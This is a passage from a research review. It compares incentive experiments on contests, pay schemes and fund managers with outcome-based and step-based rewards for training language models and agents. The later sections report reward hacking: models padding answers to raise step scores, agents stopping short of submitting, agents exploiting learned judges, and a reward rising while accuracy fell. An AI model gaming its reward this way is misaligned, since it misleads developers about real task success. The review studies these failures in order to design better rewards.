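Real contestants may misjudge the odds, dislike risk or enjoy winning for its own sake, so economists have tested the contest models in laboratories, where they can set the prizes and randomly assign people to them.

### Choosing effort and spread

Lazear and Rosen proved that a contest with a well-chosen gap between prizes can produce as much effort as paying per unit of output. *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) reports that in a 1987 experiment by Bull and colleagues, average effort was the same under both schemes but varied more in the contest. It also describes a 2010 test of Hvide's prediction that contestants take the highest risk and then work less. Contestants who chose high risk did work less, but about half of all contestants still weren't choosing it after 27 rounds.

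In their own experiment, Andersson and colleagues had 237 people in Copenhagen compete in groups of three, with each person choosing both effort and risk. The instructions compared the contest to firing old cannons. Effort meant moving the cannon forward, which raised its average distance. Risk meant lengthening the barrel, which made very long and very short shots more likely by the same amount. Both changes cost money. An unaltered cannon's result was equally likely to fall anywhere from −50 to 50, and players could raise the average by up to 30 and extend the range by up to 30 on each side. Every group played for 360 Danish crowns (about $61) under four different divisions of the money.

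| First, second and third prize | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted added spread | Actual added spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

Giving everything to the winner produced a wider spread of results than any other scheme, but it produced more effort only when compared with the flattest scheme. The differences in spread were small. The average range was about ±55.5 when the winner took everything and about ±53.8 when the top two shared the money.

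Buying much of this spread was probably a mistake. Under the last three schemes, extra spread cost money without raising the expected prize, yet people bought about 4 points of it. They bought less as they gained experience. People who scored well on a test of reflective reasoning also bought less, except under the winner-take-all scheme, where spread was worth buying. The choice of prize scheme accounted for a difference of only 0.7 to 1.7 points. People who worked harder also tended to add more spread (the correlation was 0.29), so an organiser who excluded the people who added the most spread would lose some of the hardest workers.

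### Drawing the whole range of results

A longer barrel widens the range equally in both directions, but many real gambles are lopsided. In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave 336 students at Wuhan University 100 markers each to place on scores from 0 to 50. Each marker was worth a 1% chance of getting that score, and the average of a student's markers could not exceed 9. A student could guarantee a score of 9 by putting every marker there, or put 75 on 0 and 25 on 36. The computer then drew a score for each student and awarded prizes by rank. Effort played no part, so the experiment measured only how prizes affect the choice of risk.

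The next table shows the five contests with four players. *Skewness* is positive when a few results lie far above the rest, and negative when a few lie far below.

| Prizes, lowest to highest | Predicted standard deviation | Actual standard deviation | Predicted skewness | Actual skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
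| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |

When only first place mattered, students accepted many low scores for a chance of a very high one. When only last place mattered, they chose a good chance of a slightly above-average score and a small chance of a very low one. The order of all five contests matches the theory, but the differences between the second and third rows and between the last two are too small to be statistically clear.

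Adding two players to a two-person contest, without adding a prize, raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2. Tripling the number of both players and winners should also have raised it, but had no clear effect.

In the first contest, students took less risk than the theory predicts. Some may have disliked low scores for their own sake, or found the best distribution hard to work out. An aversion to uncertain earnings can't explain the result, because there were only two possible payments and anyone who prefers more money should maximise the chance of the larger one.

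### Competition and the gathering of evidence

People can also take risks by acting before they have enough information. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, tested this with 400 students at Florida State University. For each forecast, a student was given 15 face-down cards, each red or green, chose how many to turn over, from 5 to 15, and then guessed which colour was in the majority. A correct guess added a point and a wrong one subtracted one. Students could turn over 100 cards in each block of forecasts, so checking more cards per forecast meant making fewer forecasts.

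Turning over five cards gives the right answer about 71% of the time, and twenty such forecasts score 8.3 points on average. Turning over all 15 guarantees the right answer but leaves enough cards for only about seven forecasts, and the average score falls below 7. More evidence makes the score steadier but lowers its average, and a risk-neutral student should always turn over five.

Some students earned $1.50 per point. Others competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 per point, the bottom scorer $0.50, and the rest $1.50. Brookins and colleagues calculate that turning over five cards is still the best choice for risk-neutral competitors. Students made about 13 forecasts per block under either scheme, so most checked more cards than they should have.

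The effect of competition depended on what students knew about each other. When they had no information about their peers, competitors made about 1.2 fewer forecasts than non-competitors and so gathered more evidence, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. When they had information about their peers' scores, methods or both, competitors made about one more forecast than non-competitors. The difference between these two effects is significant at the 1% level.

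These figures come from the second block, the first in which students competed or knew how their peers had done. Random assignment makes the comparison sound. However, the task can't show whether competition leads people to skip worthwhile checks, because the extra checks were not worth their cost to a risk-neutral student. Many students also used the evidence badly, and in 18.5% of forecasts the guess went against the majority of the cards the student had seen.

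### A race with a prize for speed

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a player could advance 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also earned more points in that round. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, or both received 50 if they were tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

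Even with the 90% maximum, the prize gives players a reason to take some risk. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules. Two players who always move safely each earn 59 points. If one makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the race and expects about 99 points, allowing for the 10% chance of a setback. If both always move unsafely, they tie and each expects only about 7 points.

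The main planned comparison showed no effect of maximum risk on the share of unsafe choices. Among the 338 participants analyzed, that share was 56% whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. It was 64% in the 10% version, which the researchers added later. Participants' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how safely they played.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weak and comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had just moved safely, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose an unsafe move next. The p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another that left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, being further behind was associated with a lower chance of choosing another.

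The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. The odds of an unsafe move were roughly twice as high after the opponent had made one. This suggests that players copied or retaliated against each other, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution that such associations don't isolate cause and effect. The experiment also can't show how much unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to win.

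### Pay throughout or pay for late results

Pay along the way works well in many routine jobs. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, cite a study in which windscreen installers became more productive when their employer replaced fixed wages with pay per unit of work. An installer already knows how to do the job, so extra effort is enough to raise output. Ederer and Manso studied what happens when people first have to discover a better method.

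At a Harvard laboratory, 144 people each ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district. The best location was the school, where customers wanted sweeter, cheaper, pink lemonade. Someone who moved there had to change at least two other choices to match the old profit.

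The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three pay schemes. All amounts are in francs, the experiment's currency, worth one US cent each.

| Pay | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Ended at the school | Average profit per period | Profit in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 60% | 60% | 102 | 120 |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 51% | 40% | 96 | 111 |
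| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 82% | just over 80% | 111 | 140 |

People with late pay explored most and were the most likely to find the best location. Those paid throughout mostly adjusted the previous manager's recipe. People on a fixed wage also explored, but less systematically. They spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 30 or 31 under the other schemes, and fewer of them kept careful records.

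Everyone saw their profit after every period, so the schemes changed what was rewarded without changing the feedback. This is an advantage over many comparisons of outcome and process feedback, which change both. But late pay was still a per-period reward, paid ten times in the second half, so the experiment shows the effect of not rewarding early results and doesn't test a single reward for the final result.

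The pay scheme might also have worked as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-based schemes and had them roll a die to decide which one applied. Of those whose roll gave them late pay, 69% ended at the school.

The benefit of late pay depended on people being allowed to fail. In another version, the experiment ended after ten periods for anyone whose profits were below 800 francs, a target that people could reach without leaving the business district. The share of early choices outside the district fell from 82% to 47%. Among those who reached the target, only 45% ended at the school. When people who missed the target received 250 francs in compensation, 59% of early choices were outside the district, and 65% of those who continued ended at the school.

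Huang, Jiang and Li (2026) registered a direct replication, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, with a plan to recruit at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026, with no results.

### Long research grants

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for the same effect among life scientists. It compared researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The Institute funds selected researchers for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health usually give shorter grants for specified projects.

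The Howard Hughes researchers published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations, adjusted for the papers' age, than their least-cited work from before their appointment. We would expect researchers who take more risks to have more of both hits and failures. If the institute had merely picked people who were about to become more successful, their failures should not have become more common.

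But the institute chose its researchers, and statistical matching can't remove every difference between the groups. The funding also differed in several ways, including length, flexibility and the feedback researchers received, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from later evaluation.

### Fund managers who trail at mid-year

Mutual funds offer a test of whether people who are behind gamble when the stakes are high. A manager's fees usually depend on the amount of money in the fund, and investors are quicker to put money into funds that finish the year near the top of the rankings than to take it out of funds that do badly. A manager who is behind in June may therefore have more to gain from a lucky second half than to lose from an unlucky one.

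Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns over the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how new investment in a fund responds to its annual return. They showed that towards the end of the year, funds changed the riskiness of their portfolios in ways that would be expected to attract more investment.

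Busse (2001) challenged the first result in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*. The earlier study estimated volatility from monthly returns, which provide only a few data points for each part of the year. With daily returns, the difference between trailing and leading funds disappeared, and Busse attributed the original finding to bias in the monthly estimates. Brookins and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Taylor in which leading managers took more risk than trailing ones. Leaders may have a reason to take more risk if they expect their rivals to do so.

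The threat of losing a job may explain some of the disagreement. Fang and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Kempf and others, which found that managers take less risk when they face this threat. A manager who might be dismissed for a very bad year faces something like the penalty for last place in Gilpatric's model. Fang and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Kim, which found that funds took less risk over a period when finishing near the top came to attract less extra investment. This fits the theory, but market conditions changed over the same years, and nobody assigned the incentives at random.

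### Answering for results or for procedure

Psychologists have studied a related question by telling people they will have to justify either their results or how they reached them. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) asked participants to divide money between products after an earlier choice had turned out badly. Those who expected to be assessed on their decision process put less additional money into the failing product than those who expected to be assessed on the results. People who answer for results have a reason to keep investing in the hope of a recovery, much as a trailing contestant has a reason to gamble.

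Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that holding people accountable for process encouraged them to conform to established practice, while holding them accountable for outcomes encouraged them to depart from it. Conformity protects people from careless experiments when the practice is good, but it also discourages them from replacing a practice that is wrong or has stopped working.

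Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, compared the two over a much longer period. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. The accuracy group forecast better than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. People who answered for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

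Accountability for outcomes may have done better here than in many short experiments because the tournament was long. One bad result may be bad luck, but a forecaster who sees many results can learn which habits work. These studies also changed what people expected to explain to someone else, which may affect their pride and reputation as well as any reward, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent that receives a numerical reward for each step.

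### What carries over to trained agents

Some of the difference Ederer and Manso found depends on people's attitudes to risk. The more risk-averse half of the people paid throughout explored less and were less likely to find the school. Yet exploring was worthwhile on average. If the group paid throughout had matched the late-pay group's average profit, each person would have received 1,110 francs instead of 960, a gain of $1.50. Exploration made early profits more variable, but average profits in the first ten periods were similar under all three schemes. Either people disliked the uncertainty or they expected too little from exploring. A risk-neutral agent with accurate expectations would explore under both profit-based schemes.

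A learning agent doesn't start with accurate expectations, and it may settle for the business district because it has rarely tried the school. But it usually gets many more attempts than the people in the experiment, who had to explore and earn within the same 20 periods. A developer can let an agent run thousands of stands during training and count only what it earns afterwards. If the best location never changes, the agent can learn it once and go there immediately. The human result is more relevant when each episode presents a new problem and the agent has to explore within it.

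Effort also limits the comparison between people and agents. People on the fixed wage did poorly partly because thinking and keeping records are tiresome, but a trained agent faces no penalty for effort unless the designer adds one. Some people on the fixed wage still worked hard, apparently out of interest, which an agent can't learn to do from a constant reward.

People also care about rank when no money depends on it. Brookins and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which people who were ahead preferred investments with a small chance of a large loss, while those who were behind preferred a small chance of a large gain. This happened whether or not their pay depended on rank. An agent rewarded only for its own result has no reason to care about rank, unless it has learned to from human writing.

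The effect of the early profit target is more likely to carry over to agents, because it doesn't require risk aversion. Someone who would have made 140 francs of profit per period in the second half lost 700 francs in pay by missing the target, or 450 if they received the compensation. An agent whose episode ends early after poor interim results also loses its later rewards, so even a risk-neutral agent has a reason to stay with a familiar method until it passes the interim test.

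## Language models trained on final answers, on steps and on mixtures

A language model may write dozens of steps before it answers a question, and a developer can score the answer, the steps or both. The first comparisons of these approaches used math problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check each step.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came from faulty reasoning, which can happen when two mistakes cancel. Feedback on answers alone produced about as few wrong answers as feedback on steps, and it needed less labelling. But they needed step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to make faulty reasoning rare. Their best system cut wrong answers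 from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and cut faulty reasoning among right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. They trained two *verifiers*, models that score finished solutions, but not the model that wrote the solutions. One verifier learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and the other from whether final answers were right. They then used each verifier to pick the best of many attempts.

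On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, the step-trained verifier picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the answer-trained one 63.8%. Taking the most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time. On 500 competition problems, the step-trained verifier was right 78.2% of the time, and its lead grew with the number of attempts it could choose from.

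The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models. Their large step-trained verifier replaced the human labellers and marked the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. The smaller models did best when trained on the step labels, second best on the whole-solution labels, and worst on automatic checks of the final answer. Labels therefore help more when they show where the first mistake is and when they don't count a lucky answer as a good solution.

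Reinforcement learning changes a model in whatever way raises its score from a verifier, including ways that exploit the verifier's mistakes. Using the verifier only to pick among finished solutions doesn't train the model to raise that score.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step scores

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) mainly on whether its final answers were right. Its developers had also tried process reward models, but set them aside for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing and complicates the process. The developers still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers,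 the use Lightman and colleagues had tested.

The first objection matters less for language agents, because each tool call is a natural step. Agents also have more to gain from step scores, because their attempts can be much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 23,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem on a hard mathematics competition. Agents in one software-repair experiment averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins such an attempt, a reward for the final result also penalises dozens of sound later actions.

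The second objection still holds for general-purpose scorers. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested three of them on an agent that analyses data files by writing code. The scorers missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case, the agent reported drawing a 5.5 km zone on a map, and the scorer approved the step although the zone was missing from the image. They also gave low marks to harmless failures. An agent that guesses a column name and gets an error message learns something about the file and can correct itself on the next turn.

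Qiu and colleagues then trained their own scorer, DataPRM, which can run code to check a step. It gives 1 for a sound step, 0 for a mistake that ruins the attempt, and 0.5 for a mistake the agent can correct. When each method chose an answer from 16 attempts, DataPRM was right 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for majority voting and 29.1% for a mathematics scorer 18 times DataPRM's size.

### How models exploit step scores

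A scorer can be exploited even without training. When Qiu and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 8 to 16, the accuracy of the large mathematics scorer fell from 31.3% to 29.1%. A bigger pool contains more good solutions but also more bad ones that the scorer overrates. A model in training makes far more attempts and learns to repeat the ones that score well.

A model can exploit step scores even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9 each. A wrong solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, and the model can pad it with six harmless restatements of the question that score 0.95 each. The last row instead uses the estimated chance of success given everything written so far, which starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9 for the correct solution and 0.1 for the wrong one.

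| How the steps count | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Wrong solution, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Change in the chance of success | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If the step rewards are summed, the padded wrong solution gets more than twice the reward of the correct one. If they are averaged, the wrong solution needs more padding, but 27 restatements would still raise its reward above that of the correct one.

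Using the minimum step score as the reward removes the incentive to pad, but the model then gains nothing by improving any step except the worst. One unfairly low score for a useful experiment gives the whole attempt a low reward. The minimum also favours saying very little, because a single safe remark scores 0.95. The product of the step scores, which Lightman and colleagues used for ranking, also penalises length, since twenty good steps at 0.98 each multiply to only 0.67.

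Rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success works like potential-based shaping, so a harmless restatement gets no reward. This works only if the score describes the whole attempt so far. If the score rates each step separately, the model can finish with an easy remark that scores higher than the step before it and be rewarded for the increase.

Step rewards can also lead an agent to leave out the last step. For example, a web agent might have to fill in eight fields on a form and then submit it, earning 0.1 for each correct field and 0.2 more when the site confirms the submission. The correct entries are easy to find by trial and error, so every attempt in a GRPO group may soon fill in all eight fields, earn 0.8 and stop. Submitting would raise the total to 1, but under GRPO the agent learns only from differences in reward within a group, and these attempts all earn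 the same.

Withholding all reward until a submission is confirmed does little to fix this. Every attempt then earns 0 instead of 0.8, so the agent still has no differences to learn from, and it also loses the reward for correct fields. If it submits successfully once in a hundred attempts, only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a successful submission.

A larger bonus doesn't help either, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one of eight attempts submits and they are otherwise identical, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 whether the bonus is 0.2 or 20. The developer has to make submissions more common first, for instance by training on demonstrations, and can add the hard condition later.

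In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends a similar order after a series of failed runs on small clusters. Developers should start with supervised examples, turn to partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and make the reward depend on a correct answer once the model begins to exploit the partial credit. In one failed run, the reward rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

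Agents can exploit learned judges of the final result too. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents to operate a web browser, presentation software and an operating system. They scored every training attempt twice, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with fixed rules that inspected the result. With CUAJudge, an existing pass-or-fail judge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points according to the judge but by only 5.1 according to the rules. With SeekJudge, their own judge, it rose by 13.7 points according to the judge and 9.5 according to the rules.

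Some of that gap may reflect mistakes in the rules. In a separate check of 71 cases where fixed rules and another AI judge disagreed, a person who didn't know which verdict came from which agreed with the judge in 48.

### Mixing the two scores

Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM in training, with the reward

(1 − β) × outcome + β × average step score

and β set to 0.5. If the scorer's mark for the last step disagrees with the actual outcome, the outcome replaces it.

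With these settings, padding can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. An attempt with a wrong answer earns less than 0.5, because its outcome and its last step both score 0, while an attempt with a right answer earns more than 0.5. Step scores therefore only affect how an attempt ranks against others with the same outcome. If β were larger, a wrong answer with many high-scoring steps could earn more than a right answer with low-scoring ones.

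On both test sets, the agent trained on the mixed reward did better than the one trained on the outcome reward alone, with accuracies of 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench. The two also differed in exploration, as measured by *entropy*, or how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. With the outcome reward alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising, while with the mixed reward, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising.

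In the usual units, these values would correspond to picking the more likely of two words about 97.5% and 95.6% of the time. This small difference applies to every word, so it can add up over a long attempt. Low entropy isn't harmful in itself, since a model that reliably produces the right answer doesn't need to vary its attempts. Here, though, the chance that at least one of three attempts was right improved under the mixture but not under the outcome reward.

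This may be because GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group. Qiu and colleagues used groups of four attempts. If all questions were equally hard, a model that was right 78% of the time would get four identical outcomes on about 37% of them, and it would learn nothing from the outcome reward on those questions. The share is higher when difficulty varies. When the reward also includes step scores, the attempts still receive different rewards, so the model continues to learn.

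The same arithmetic makes β a misleading measure of balance. When all four attempts fail, the outcome term is the same for each and cancels out. GRPO then divides by the spread of the remaining step scores, which scales them back to full size. In that group, a step weight of 0.01 would have the same effect as a weight of 0.5. On the hardest questions, the model therefore learns only from the step scorer, and the outcome term can't correct the scorer's mistakes.

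Wan and colleagues gave steps a heavier weight, adding twice the average of SeekJudge's step scores to its overall score for each attempt. In one comparison, with a single model and the presentation software, success on new tasks was 33.6% with the overall score alone, 35.9% with a pass or fail from the same judge, and 38.8% with the step scores added. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the 5.2-point gain over the overall score is promising, but the 2.9-point gain over pass or fail could easily be chance.

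That design still gives every action in an attempt the same credit. The researchers also tried adding each step's own score to that step's credit, which should give the model more precise feedback on what it did well. Compared with the first design, this changed success in the three environments by −1.7, +1.5 and −10.0 points for one model, and by −4.9, −4.6 and +10.3 points for the other. The researchers concluded that it brought no consistent gain.

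Averaging may help because the judge is often wrong about individual steps. On a test with human labels, 44.5% of the steps SeekJudge marked as errors were actually errors, and it found only 33.1% of all errors. Some of these mistakes cancel in an average over many steps, so the average can still separate a good attempt from a bad one. When each step receives its own score, each mistake affects training directly.

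### Paying each turn for progress towards the answer

Developers who know the correct answer can measure progress without training a step scorer. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained search agents that could make up to 60 tool calls before answering. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates how likely it would be to write the correct answer given everything found so far. The gap d is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant, so it shrinks as the evidence accumulates. The basic credit for a turn is

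log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

A turn that halves the gap earns 0.69, wherever the agent started. In the example below, the gap starts at 4.

| Turn | Gap afterwards | Basic credit | Credit averaged over three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, which finds a useful link | 4 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Open the page | 2 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Repeat the search | 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Open a second page | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

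The basic credits add up to log(4/1), or 1.39, however many useless turns the agent inserts. But the first search earns nothing, even though it found the link. Tao and colleagues therefore credit each turn with a weighted average of its own progress and that of the next two turns. The first search now earns 0.23, but the repeated search earns 0.31 because a useful turn follows it. They acknowledge that averaging removes the exact protection against padding.

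They add this credit to the GRPO advantage for a correct final answer, with a weight of 0.2 on the turn credit and 1 on the answer. Across four search benchmarks, the smaller of two models averaged 34.0% with turn credit and 29.5% with the final reward alone. The larger model averaged 38.1% and 32.5%. The agents that received turn credit also learned to make longer searches earlier in training. With only a final reward, a longer search that still ends in a wrong answer gains nothing, so the agent has less reason to keep searching.

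As the researchers gave step credit more weight, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 33.6% to 35.6%, then fell to 34.5% and 31.1%. With the longest look-ahead window they tried, accuracy was 28.9%, below the 30.0% achieved with the final reward alone, probably because so many turns received credit for discoveries they hadn't caused. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

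Unlike the mixture in the data-analysis experiment, this method doesn't rescale the turn credit within each group, so the turn credit keeps its small weight when every attempt fails. However, the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply, because the method credits each turn for nearby progress and not for everything that follows it.

The method also needs a short, known answer. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to questions without one. It groups the agent's own answers by meaning and gives more weight to answers that are common and that the retrieved documents support. It then rewards each turn for making the attempt's eventual answer more likely. If five of eight attempts answer "Paris" and three answer "Lyon", equal progress earns 0.625 towards Paris and 0.375 towards Lyon, before any adjustment for evidence.

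On seven search benchmarks, this method did better than methods that score only whole attempts and don't use a known answer, and it did nearly as well as training on correct answers. But an attempt also earns credit for approaching a wrong answer, and a common wrong answer earns the most unless the documents contradict it.

### Partial credit first, all or nothing later

A developer can also change the balance during training. In *RISK*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to research online merchants in a web browser. One reply from the agent can contain several actions, such as typing a name and then clicking a button. In the first of six passes through the data, the reward was the share of those actions that matched a reference list. In the other five, it depended on whether the whole reply matched.

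With this schedule, the agent completed 82.8% of multi-step tasks, compared with 80.6% when the reward was all or nothing from start to finish, a difference of seven tasks out of the 320 tested. Partial credit made the reward rise faster at first, but keeping it throughout training gave no better results than never using it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model becomes complacent when partial rewards are available.

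A risk-neutral agent can prefer different strategies under partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose it can write either a risky reply that is entirely right 40% of the time and entirely wrong otherwise, or a cautious one that always gets half the actions right. Under partial credit, the average reward is 0.4 for the risky reply and 0.5 for the cautious one, so the agent chooses the cautious reply. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the averages are 0.4 and 0, so it chooses the risky one. If a half-finished task has no value, all-or-nothing scoring reflects what the developer wants, but it may give the agent very little to learn from early in training.

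This order seems to contradict the experiments by Park and colleagues, in which simulated robots did best when guidance arrived later in training. However, the browser agent had already learned from examples of complete tasks, so it didn't have to discover the basic actions. Its training also rewarded single replies rather than whole tasks, so the result is weak evidence about schedules for long tasks.

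### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

Uesato and colleagues had noticed that a reward model's outputs could come to resemble step feedback without the model being trained on any. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, use the same effect to train a judge. The judge writes out its reasoning about a solution, marks each step as valid or not, and then decides whether the final result is correct. Training rewards only this last decision and used just 3,200 solutions with known outcomes.

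In mathematics, one small model's F1 score for finding the first faulty step, which balances mistakes found against false alarms, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 with training. In agent tasks, the same model located the first error 43.7% of the time before training and 49.1% afterwards. These gains aren't directly comparable because the measures differ. But Fan and colleagues also compared the improvements in step checking and in verdicts, and found that more of the improvement in verdicts carried over to step checking in mathematics than in agent tasks.

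They explain this with a lower bound on how much the judge's written reasoning must reveal about which steps are valid:

uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning − uncertainty due to the judge's errors − uncertainty that remains when every step's validity is known

Suppose the verdict starts as an even guess, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the trained judge is wrong 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid almost settles whether the answer is right. If that knowledge leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps (1 − 0.47 − 0.1). Valid steps can settle less for an agent, which may take only valid steps and still fail because it never looked in the right place. If knowing the steps leaves 0.5 bits, the minimum drops to 0.03 bits.

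The judge's step checking improved by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels without reasoning first. The method can also fail without the reward showing it. One model's verdicts kept improving while its step checking first improved and then got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions.

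This experiment trained a judge, so it doesn't show that an agent rewarded only for results will reason more carefully. But it does weaken DeepSeek's objection to the cost of step labels, at least in mathematics.

### Why the results differ

The table summarises the training experiments. Each result compares the method with the same training without step rewards, except where the table says otherwise.

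| Experiment | Task | Weight on steps | Result | Failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | data analysis | half | higher accuracy; entropy 0.18 instead of 0.12 | general scorers punish useful trial and error |
| Wan and colleagues, average step score | operating software | 2, against 1 for the overall score | 38.8% instead of 33.6% | one model and one application |
| Wan and colleagues, separate credit per step | operating software | a further 2 on each step's own score | −10.0 to +10.3 points against the average | no consistent gain |
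| Tao and colleagues | web search | 0.2, against 1 for the answer | 34.0% instead of 29.5%; 38.1% instead of 32.5% | too much weight or too long a window lowers accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | merchant research | partial credit for one pass in six | 82.8% instead of 80.6% | no benefit if partial credit continues |
| Fan and colleagues | judging solutions | none | step checking up from 60.3 to 85.2 in mathematics and from 43.7% to 49.1% in agent tasks, against the untrained judge | step checking can decline while verdicts improve |

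The weights in the third column are not on a common scale, because one experiment adds step scores before GRPO rescales the reward, another adds them afterwards, and the scores have different ranges. These results therefore don't show how large the step weight should be in general.

Much of the variation seems to depend on how much the model can learn from the final result alone. Models often solve grade-school problems, so Uesato and colleagues could reduce wrong answers without step feedback. Search agents that start with 7% or 8% accuracy produce many groups in which every attempt fails, so a measure of progress can add more. This agrees with the theory of learning from totals, in which step rewards matter most when the agent's experience contains few successes.

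The source of the step score matters at least as much. The browser agent's partial credit came from a reference list and the search agents' credit came from the correct answer, so neither relied on a judge's opinion of whether a step looked sensible. SeekJudge judged steps from screenshots, and its scores helped when averaged but not reliably when applied step by step. DataPRM also judged each step, but it could run code to check its judgements, and the outcome had enough weight to keep wrong answers below right ones.

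Several of these comparisons change more than the balance between steps and outcomes. SeekJudge did better than fixed rules by 3.3 points on average, but it differed from them in its verdicts, its finer scale and its step term. The weight sweep by Tao and colleagues is the cleanest test of the balance because it kept the task, the model and the measure of progress the same. Accuracy was highest at a moderate weight, but even the largest weight gave 31.1% accuracy, slightly better than the final reward alone.

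## Guessing or abstaining when only the answer is scored

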